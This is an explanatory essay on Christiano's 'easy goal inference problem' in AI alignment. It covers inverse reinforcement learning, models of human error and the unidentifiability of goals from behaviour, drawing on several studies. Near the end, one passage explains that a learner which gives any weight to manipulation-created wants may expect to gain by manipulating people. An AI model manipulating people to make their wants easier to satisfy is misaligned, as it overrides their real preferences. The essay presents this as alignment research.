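# "The easy goal inference problem is still hard": Paul Christiano on modelling human error

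## The task Christiano set: finding a person's goals from everything they would do

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* is a short essay on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The American researcher Paul Christiano published it on his blog in 2015. It examines a plan in which a machine watches a person, works out what they want, and helps them get it. People make mistakes, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their goals. Christiano asked whether a machine could infer the person's goals despite these mistakes if it had unlimited computing power and knew everything the person would ever do. He concluded that nobody knew how to build a machine that could, because it would need a model of the person's mistakes and there was no general way to get one.

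A policy is a complete rule for what someone does after any sequence of observations. A reward function represents a goal by giving each situation or action a numerical score. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function behind observed behaviour. Researchers often prefer IRL to copying the behaviour directly when a system must outperform people, work in new surroundings or be interpretable, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

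Inferring reward from behaviour requires a view of how well the person pursues their goals. A driver who turns into a dead end may live there, or may have misread the map. An error model describes how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their goals. Every IRL method needs one, even if it only assumes that people make no errors. Introducing a podcast interview on the subject, Filan (2020) said that people do not pursue their goals optimally, and that nobody can code in exactly how they fall short because nobody knows.

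The essay appeared again three years later in *Value Learning*, a series of posts that Rohin Shah collated for the Alignment Forum, an online hub for alignment researchers. Shah (2018) announced the forum's launch and the series in *Alignment Newsletter #31*. The essay is the second of six posts in the opening part of the series. Shah added a note at the top stating what he considered the key point, that inferring preferences well enough to support superhuman performance requires an understanding of human bias, which seems very hard to get even from infinite data. Arbital's copy of the essay, filed under Christiano's "AI control blog", lacks the note.

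### The plan and its idealised version

The plan is for a system to observe what its user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps working alongside the user and asking clarifying questions. Christiano called this a particularly promising angle on AI safety. Researchers could already build systems that watch users and try to help, so the work could begin at once. Many of the applications had commercial value, and each difficulty would show up in a concrete model. The work would also give a fairly clear sign of whether the ability to control AI was falling behind the ability to build it.

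Christiano doubted the plan's assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values that agent is pursuing. To isolate this assumption, he removed nearly everything else that could go wrong. In his "easy goal inference problem", the solver has no algorithmic limitations and has the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants."

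The lookup table removes every limit on data, covering even situations that the person will never meet. No such table could exist, because with only ten distinguishable observations per step there are 10^100 possible sequences of a hundred steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the post before Christiano's in the series, describes the same idealisation as being allowed to put someone in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of their life so far, and see what they do. The machine therefore never faces a situation unlike those it learned from, whereas in practice such situations are a common cause of failure.

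One commenter on Shah's post objected that a person with a different life history becomes a different person with different values, so such a table might not describe one consistent set of wants. Shah replied that one could start from the person as they are now and keep their real memories, but he did not plan to take up the issue in the series. The objection seems fair, and if it holds, it makes the "easy" problem harder.

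With unlimited computation, a machine could test every candidate goal against every row of the table, so a failure could not be due to a slow search or to an algorithm that settled on a poor answer too early. Nor could it be due to human wants being too vague for an exact formula, because the task accepts an approximation and does not require a utility function (a single numerical score for outcomes). Christiano thought the problem would still be very tough if it were simplified even further, to a human making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

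The names caused some confusion on the Forum. Shah's note says that the essay analyses "ambitious value learning", which means inferring a person's values so fully that a machine could safely maximise them, while the title refers to an "easy" problem. A reader of Christiano's repost asked whether he and Shah disagreed about the difficulty. Shah answered that the easy goal inference problem is ambitious value learning with infinite computation and infinite data about human behaviour. The word "easy" refers to those two assumptions. Christiano confirmed that he had meant by "goal inference" what others meant by "value learning", and that he had taken the ambitious part, doing much better than humans, for granted.

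### From copying to improving

Ana is an invented chess novice who notices threats close to her pieces but overlooks bishops at the far end of a long diagonal, so she repeatedly loses her queen to them. She also likes to give up a pawn in the opening because she enjoys the open, attacking positions that follow. A machine with Ana's complete policy can predict all of this. If it plays the moves it predicts, it gives up the pawn and then loses the queen, as she would. Its predictions are already as accurate as possible, and it plays at Ana's level.

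To play better on Ana's behalf, the machine has to throw out part of her policy and keep the rest. Losing the queen looks like a mistake. It is less clear whether sacrificing the pawn is one, since a strong player might call the sacrifice unsound while Ana sees it as the point of playing. The error model settles such cases by specifying which of her habits are failures to get what she wants and, by implication, which express what she wants. This is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

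In machine learning, people usually choose between models by keeping the one that predicts better. That method can't separate the three accounts of Ana in the table below, because each one, once filled in with enough detail, predicts every move she makes.

| Assumption about Ana's errors | Goal that then fits her games | What a helper with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| She overlooks distant bishops | To win, in open attacking games | Give up the pawn, protect the queen |
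| She overlooks distant bishops and overrates open positions | To win by any sound means | Keep the pawn, protect the queen |
| She makes no errors | To reach open games in which distant bishops take her queen | Give up the pawn, lose the queen |

All three accounts predict every move correctly, so comparing predicted moves with actual moves cannot distinguish them. Collecting more games would not help, because the lookup table already contains every game she could play. Most readers will rightly dismiss the last row as absurd, but they do so using knowledge of chess and people that is not in the table. Chess is also a relatively easy case, because its rules state what counts as winning.

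Real chess programs show the same gap between predicting and improving. Maia-2 is a neural network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating will make, mistakes included. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that the network assigned higher probability than its predecessor to the moves people had actually played, and that this advantage was larger on blunders and errors than on optimal moves.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied the internal states of the same network, Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at its lowest skill setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the internal states with about 96% accuracy, which barely changed between novice and expert settings. The information needed for a better move was largely present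 even when the network output the blunder. The researchers then retrained only the final layer to output the best move, and accuracy in the lowest skill band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They could identify the best move because they had kept only positions where the network's expert setting agreed with a chess engine, but no comparable engine exists for most human decisions.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one network design both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. When trained on human games, the network matched 57.1% of the moves people made, a record. A separate version, trained on games an engine played against itself, added over 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. The two versions differed in their training target, which the researchers chose.

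There is an apparent counterexample to Christiano's claim, since imitators do sometimes outperform the people they imitate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. Suppose a network imitates a mixture of *k* players exactly. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs:

R(imitator) = (1/*k*) × [R(player 1) + … + R(player *k*)]

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so in this setting an exact imitator never beats its best source. The researchers also trained networks on the games of weak players and had them almost always play the move they gave the highest probability, a technique called low-temperature sampling. Networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached about 1500. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles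 a 1500-rated player with random slips added, while a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one.

This result supports Christiano more than it undermines him. Always choosing the most probable move amounts to an error model, in which rare choices are slips and common choices are sound. It works where that is true. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a model learned from 100 sources, each right about only a fifth of the facts, and answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the sources erred independently. The researchers caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote will not remove. They describe another way to improve performance, in which a model draws its answers from whichever sources know the subject, but this too relies on an assumption about error, that people write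 more about what they understand than about what they get wrong. Neither method would save Ana's queen, because her blind spot is constant and her most probable move is therefore the blunder.

### Beyond narrow domains

Christiano accepted that simple error models are good enough in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. His example is driving from one place to another, where the goal is plain and treating the driver's deviations as random noise does little harm. He doubted that such models would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where a decision's consequences spread well beyond any simple domain. People would also most like a machine to do better than the available experts in these areas, so copying the experts would not be enough.

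In such areas it is not even clear what a person without errors would do. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would therefore most likely be something like "reproductive success", which is not what people mean by a person's values. He expected that describing how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

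Cognitive science might supply the missing account, but Christiano thought it much more likely to show that the question is ill-defined, and he had no answer for what to do then. This possibility is arguably the most unsettling in the essay, because further research would not remove it. A machine acting for someone needs a standard for acting well even if there is no fact about what that person "really" wants.

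### What ordinary progress leaves over

Christiano also expected that "business as usual" in AI would lead to systems that predict human behaviour relatively well and emulate experts. He therefore cared about what he called the residual, meaning whatever one needs to know to control AI beyond what one needs to know to build it. If commercial research was going to produce such systems anyway, people worried about control would do better to work on the problems that prediction leaves unsolved.

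The forecast has held up fairly well. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on the language model Centaur, researchers fine-tuned the model on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks from psychology experiments, and it outperformed the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists several successors that extend the method to large social surveys and social media. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur generates behaviour of its own, the results diverge systematically from human data.

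*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Psychologists may dispute that, but the problem that remains in Christiano's account is similar. Training on people's choices rewards a model equally for predicting foolish and wise choices, and gives it no information about which are which.

Christiano wrote that the problem "remains wide open" and that researchers had made very little headway on the general case. He did not prove that it was insoluble, and he allowed that someone might yet solve the whole control problem by using IRL in simple domains as a building block, perhaps without much complication. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that even a complete policy does not determine a person's goals without assumptions that observation cannot supply. Their theorem does not rule out a method that adds suitable assumptions.

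Christiano thought researchers could reasonably leave the problem until it came up, but he saw useful work to do in advance. He advised those who study IRL for AI control to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes, and to what goes wrong when a system looks for a better policy than the one it learned from. He also called for more theoretical research on the problem, partly because it might suggest other practical approaches that researchers could test.

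## Writing an error model by hand

Researchers who need an error model usually write down a simple one. The most popular is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often and that random noise is their only error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β × Q(*s*, *a*′))

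P(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a person in situation *s* takes action *a*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and act optimally afterwards. The sum covers every available action. β sets the amount of noise. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action. Every action has some probability, so no single observation can rule out the model.

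If someone smokes on 90% of the occasions when they could and β = 1, the odds of 9 to 1 mean that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to them than abstaining. Suppose the modeller then adds a temptation term of 3 to the error model, which pushes the person towards smoking without making it any better for them. The total push must still be 2.2 to produce the same behaviour, so the difference in value is now 2.2 − 3, and abstaining is worth about 0.8 more. Both models predict 90% exactly and differ only in the temptation term, which the modeller chose. But a helper relying on the first would offer cigarettes, while a helper relying on the second would keep them out of sight.

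Treating a systematic error as random is a serious problem, but choosing the wrong β only misjudges how random people are, which does much less harm. If β were 2, the gap in the first model would shrink from 2.2 to 1.1, but smoking would still come out ahead. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that an expert who is noisier or less noisy than the learner assumes only rescales the inferred reward.

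### Errors with a pattern

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a model of a person who may hold false beliefs and who discounts the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, the value of a reward *d* days away is divided by 1 + *d*. This person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them today. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives, they take the $100 instead.

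Some people foresee such reversals and others do not. In the paper's running example, a person wants lunch at a vegetarian cafe, and the shortest route passes a donut shop. A "naive" planner takes the shortest route and gives in once the donuts are close. A "sophisticated" planner foresees this, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The researchers used this model to infer a person's preferences from an observed walk. They considered many combinations of five unknowns: how much the person likes each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own reversals, and how noisy their choices are. A program computed the probability of the walk under each combination, then used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination given the walk. The unknowns have to be inferred together because different combinations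 can explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who takes a long detour to the cafe might be avoiding donuts, or might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

In one test the program was given three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the cafe. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because the trip to the cafe involved a detour that only someone avoiding temptation would make. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

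Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The reported 95% interval, plus or minus 7 points, includes 50%, so the result does not establish that most people would draw the same inference as the model. The interval may also be too narrow. If each of the 50 gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide.

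The paper's other experiments give the approach better support. In one, 120 people who had seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated explanations for a single walk, and they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were the three that the model ranked highest. But these experiments only measure agreement with human intuition, since nobody knows what an invented diner wants. Evans and colleagues listed finding a standard other than human intuition among their priorities for further work.

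### What the person could do and what they knew

A model that gets a person's psychological biases right can still be wrong about their circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans made this point in a post that Shah included in the *Value Learning* series. If a learner wrongly believes that someone could have taken a certain action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it. For example, a learner that doesn't know a railway line has closed may infer that a commuter who drives instead dislikes trains.

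It can even be unclear what counts as an action. In one of their examples, a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in video has to label the blow as a choice or as something else, and either label builds in a contentious assumption about whether reflexes reveal values. The learner cannot check this assumption because it never observes the mental process behind the blow.

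A learner can make similar mistakes about what a person knows. If someone walks to a cafe for a drink, unaware that it has closed, a learner that assumes they knew would conclude that they wanted a walk. A person who knows more than the learner assumes can look irrational while following an excellent plan.

### How accurate the model has to be

No hand-written model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

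The discouraging result applies whenever actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions the learner observed. These intervals are too narrow to affect overall behaviour much, but they contain all of the learner's evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right, since real biases do not depend on which actions someone recorded.

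The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameter, the unknown number that the learner wants to find. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, this means that an action which has become less attractive as the parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. Under this condition,

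expected squared reward error ≤ (2/*c*) × KL divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The divergence here is an average over the situations that the person meets. If it is 0.02 and *c* is 1, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. If *c* is only 0.01, the same divergence allows an expected squared error of up to 4, so the bound is useful only when *c* is not too small. The condition can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

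They tested the relationship in three settings:

- **Gridworlds.** In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated agent could make for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer stopping point worth 1. It had to avoid lava, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to find the value of the goal among 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The researchers made the agent increasingly overconfident about its control, or increasingly short-sighted.
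- **Lunar Lander.** In this game a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the position of the pad from 32 candidates. The simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The researchers repeated the inference on 10 samples of 10,000 observations each.
- **Human players.** The researchers pooled the games of 10 people and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner began with a model of near-optimal play, and the researchers mixed in a growing share of the imitated human play.

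In the simulations, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In the human test, it fell steadily as the model improved, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a disastrous inference. These results are somewhat reassuring, but in every test the unknown goal was a single number. In the human test, the researchers also improved the model by adding the correct answer to it, which someone without a good account of human error could not do.

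Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward best explains the person's behaviour, and they treat whether this is true as a separate question. Their guarantee therefore does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour cannot single out a goal.

### The exact conditions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dropped the assumption of a unique reward and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also objected to measuring reward error as the distance between two sets of numbers. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the goal the same. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, even though they lead to opposite behaviour. Their measure instead compares how two rewards rank all possible policies. It is 0 when the rankings are the same, 1 when they are opposite,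 and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

They used this measure to find the exact conditions under which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality still gives roughly the right reward. The inferred reward is sure to be close to the true one only if the person behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational agent with a slightly different goal would. The smoker in the example above doesn't meet this condition, because a Boltzmann-rational agent who behaved the same way would have the opposite goal.

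Any mistake in β passes the test, but even the smallest mistake in the discount factor fails it. The discount factor is the number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose we change a goal by adding 900 to the reward for one step and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 and the two changes cancel, so their behaviour stays the same. For someone with a factor of 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, leaving a net gain of 10. Larger changes leave a larger gain, which can outweigh everything else in the goal. A learner that has the discount factor slightly wrong therefore cannot rule out goals that are very far from the truth. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for mistakes about how actions affect the world.

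These theorems are compatible with the experiments of Hong and colleagues, in which a somewhat wrong discount factor did limited damage, because the learners consider different sets of goals. In the gridworlds, only the value of one square was unknown, so the learner never considered a goal with 900 added in one place and 1,000 subtracted in another. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and a single bad pair is enough to fail their test. They accept that a shorter list of candidates might avoid the problem, as long as the true goal is on it.

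A designer can often write such a list for a narrow task like parking a car. Writing one is much harder for the broad tasks that concerned Christiano, such as running a company, where nobody can say in advance which few numbers are unknown. The theorems show only that inference is not guaranteed to succeed in these cases, not that it will usually fail.

### When mistakes are informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that a learner with the correct error model could often infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. A biased person's behaviour may vary with their goal in situations where a rational person would do the same thing whatever their goal.

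Their driving simulation shows how this happens. The driver had one of four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goal, so the learner still gave the true goal almost exactly the one-in-four probability it had started with. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gave their true goal a probability of about one half.

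The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, though, the learner did better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and even if it confused two kinds of short-sightedness. The study used only simulated people, and the learner usually chose from a few dozen possible goals, so the result is compatible with that of Hong and colleagues.

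More recent work has added other kinds of error. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, modelled people with imperfect memory. Their simulated agent looks at an object in one room of a maze and must then walk to the matching object elsewhere. At every step it may forget what it saw. Agents with a 40% chance of forgetting learned to take a longer look first, and agents with a 70% chance went back to check. An agent that forgot everything immediately guessed without looking first. From 100 steps of behaviour, the method estimated the forgetting rate (from 0 to 1) with an average error of 0.0087.

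This accuracy is impressive, but Zhu and colleagues gave the method the layout of the maze, the general form of the memory failure and the agent's goal. When the goal is known, deviations from good play reveal the error. Christiano's problem is harder because both the goal and the error are unknown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's policy stays fixed, and models someone who is still learning what to do.

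### Signs of a wrong error model

Practitioners cannot compare an inferred goal with the true one, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

A wrong error model can produce a high estimate of noise for someone whose mistakes are regular. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only random errors gave a very high probability that the person did not care about the task. When the person did it, that probability jumped back to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that the person did not care.

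A learner with the wrong error model can also infer a goal that nobody would recognise as their own. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches someone forget their passwords and infers that they enjoy resetting them. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests for this kind of error. Its simulated people fail to notice parts of their surroundings, but the learner assumes that they notice everything, so it can wrongly infer a reward for crossing patches of ice to explain their routes.

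A wrong model may also fail when circumstances change. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on the hundredth, a model in which they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. Offering them a shortcut would expose the mistake, because the model predicts they will turn it down. Practitioners can look for such cases instead of relying on average accuracy.

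It also helps to repeat the inference with slightly different assumptions, such as a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. If the preferred option changes, the result depends more on the assumption than on the data. Collecting more data will not necessarily fix this. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which additional comparisons between options reduced the statistical error but did not remove the effect of a fixed mistake about beliefs.

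The smoker might show none of these signs. Steinhardt and Evans describe a man who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. People who doubt the theory rely on their knowledge of addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

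## Learning the error model from behaviour

A designer who can't write down a person's errors might hope to learn them from data. The learning system would then have to infer from the same behaviour both what the person wants and what errors they make. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this task under Christiano's generous assumption that the system already has the person's complete policy.

They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is the function that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their errors. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy π:

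*p*(*R*) = π

The learner knows the policy π and has to find *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with any reward function.

The learner is like someone who has to name two numbers knowing only that they multiply to 12. Any first number except zero works, given the right second number. This problem is called unidentifiability, meaning that several different goals fit all possible data equally well.

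### Tea in the morning, coffee in the evening

Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and coffee every evening. All four accounts in the table produce exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: picks the drink with the highest immediate reward | 1 for tea in the morning or coffee in the evening, 0 for anything else | Tea, then coffee |
| Anti-greedy: picks the drink with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for tea in the morning or coffee in the evening, 0 for anything else | Coffee, then tea |
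| Indifferent: picks tea in the morning and coffee in the evening whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Picks by taste and forgets that coffee disturbs sleep | Pleasant drinks and a good night's sleep | Tea, then decaffeinated coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate pairs and showed how to build all three for any policy. The fourth is the kind of account a friend might give.

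A helper that cannot choose between such accounts has no safe option. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the helper does not know which is right. If it always serves tea, it may lose 2, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever drink is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half the worst possible loss.

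Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. They cannot infer the scale of a person's rewards from behaviour, but this does no harm. Optimal behaviour in one environment may also fit several goals, but Skalse and Abate cite work showing that data from several environments can narrow these down. When the person's errors are unknown, more environments may not help, because an indifferent planner can reproduce whatever the person does in each of them.

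### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would work for goal inference. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

A short program can recover the policy from any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it wraps the policy in a function that ignores the reward, and sets the reward to zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be.

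Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

Adding two minus signs to a sensible model of a person, one to their goals and one to how they pursue them, produces a model in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is reliably bad at getting it. This change takes very little extra code.

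Armstrong and Mindermann proved outright that any reward function can fit and that the degenerate pairs reproduce the policy, but their results about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which basic operations such as negation take little code. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account, making that account the simplest. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

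The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account must contain a lot of detail about the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a sensible account has to include. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds, so choosing one account adds information that is not in the behaviour.

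This conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. A sensible account is complex, but so is the policy. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour computes what they want and then the errors they make in pursuing it. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that whole program plus some wrapping, so the sensible account would be simpler. The paper doesn't rule this out. But it seems unlikely if Christiano was right that behaviour comes from a mess of interacting processes, because the shortest program might then describe those processes without any part that corresponds to a goal.

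Even if the sensible account were the simplest, it would be only slightly simpler than its opposite. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But changing the programming language can shift program lengths by more than ten bits in either direction, so those odds may favour the wrong account.

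The argument does not undermine physics, where researchers are right to prefer simple laws even though a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens would also explain the history of the universe. Physicists use simplicity to choose between theories that make different predictions, and experiments can then check the choice. The learner in this problem already predicts everything correctly, so no further observation of behaviour could show that it has divided the policy in the wrong place.

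Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs but would still allow others, such as one in which the tea drinker is indifferent in the morning and greedy in the evening.

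### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a learner cannot deduce from behaviour what counts as a goal or a mistake, so it needs premises about them, called normative assumptions. They compared their conclusion to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

People seem to infer each other's goals without any such theory. They can tell that a friend running after a departing train wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people as well as machines. Since people do judge each other's goals, and often agree, they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. This answers the objection but leaves open how many such assumptions there are and how hard it would be to give them to a machine.

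Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, for instance marking a case of anchoring as a bias, and add the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. This gives the learner a rough concept of a preference, which it can then refine using psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

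In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong points out that the brain reuses its machinery, so moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. He also notes that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. The learner would then classify the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere. Giving it more to read might not help, because without some grasp of what a preference is, it would treat a psychology paper as more behaviour to predict, as a sceptical listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. Language models' ability to discuss human mistakes is some evidence for the optimistic scenario, but these models draw on people's judgements as well as their behaviour.

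The choice of assumptions matters even more when a machine can influence the person. If someone buys a product because of a manipulative advert, the purchase is consistent with the person wanting the product and with the advert overriding what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may expect to gain by manipulating people, because it can create a want that is easy to satisfy.

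### A test with simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a learner could infer people's biases from their behaviour using only a few broad assumptions. They cite Christiano's post alongside Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem to explain why a learner needs any assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then added either that the learner knows the person's goal in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

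The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One acted optimally, and five others each had a different bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The researchers also made a noisy version of each of the six.

The learner's planner was a neural network that estimated the value of each square by repeated updates. If the researchers knew the rewards, they could train the network to match a demonstrator's behaviour. They could also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched the behaviour.

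Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. When some goals were known, the learner used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. When no goals were known, the researchers first trained the planner, a neural network, to imitate a simulated optimal agent. They then adjusted the planner and rewards to fit the demonstrations, in turn or jointly. To score each method, they planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

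| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from a near-optimal planner, then adjust planner and rewards in turn | 85.0% |
| Start from a near-optimal planner, then adjust both jointly | 86.4% |
| No near-optimal start, adjust in turn | −3.9% |
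| No near-optimal start, adjust jointly | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but results differed greatly between noisy and noiseless demonstrators. For the six without noise, assuming optimality and learning from known rewards both averaged 86.6%. Assuming optimality failed mainly when there was noise, and earned only 8.5% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. Learning had its clearest advantage with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it earned over 98% with known rewards, while assuming Boltzmann rationality earned about 76%.

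The last two rows give results without a normative assumption about the person's competence. The jointly trained version earned 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the reward it inferred hardly depended on the demonstrator. The planner may have accounted for all of the behaviour, as the indifferent planner does for the tea drinker.

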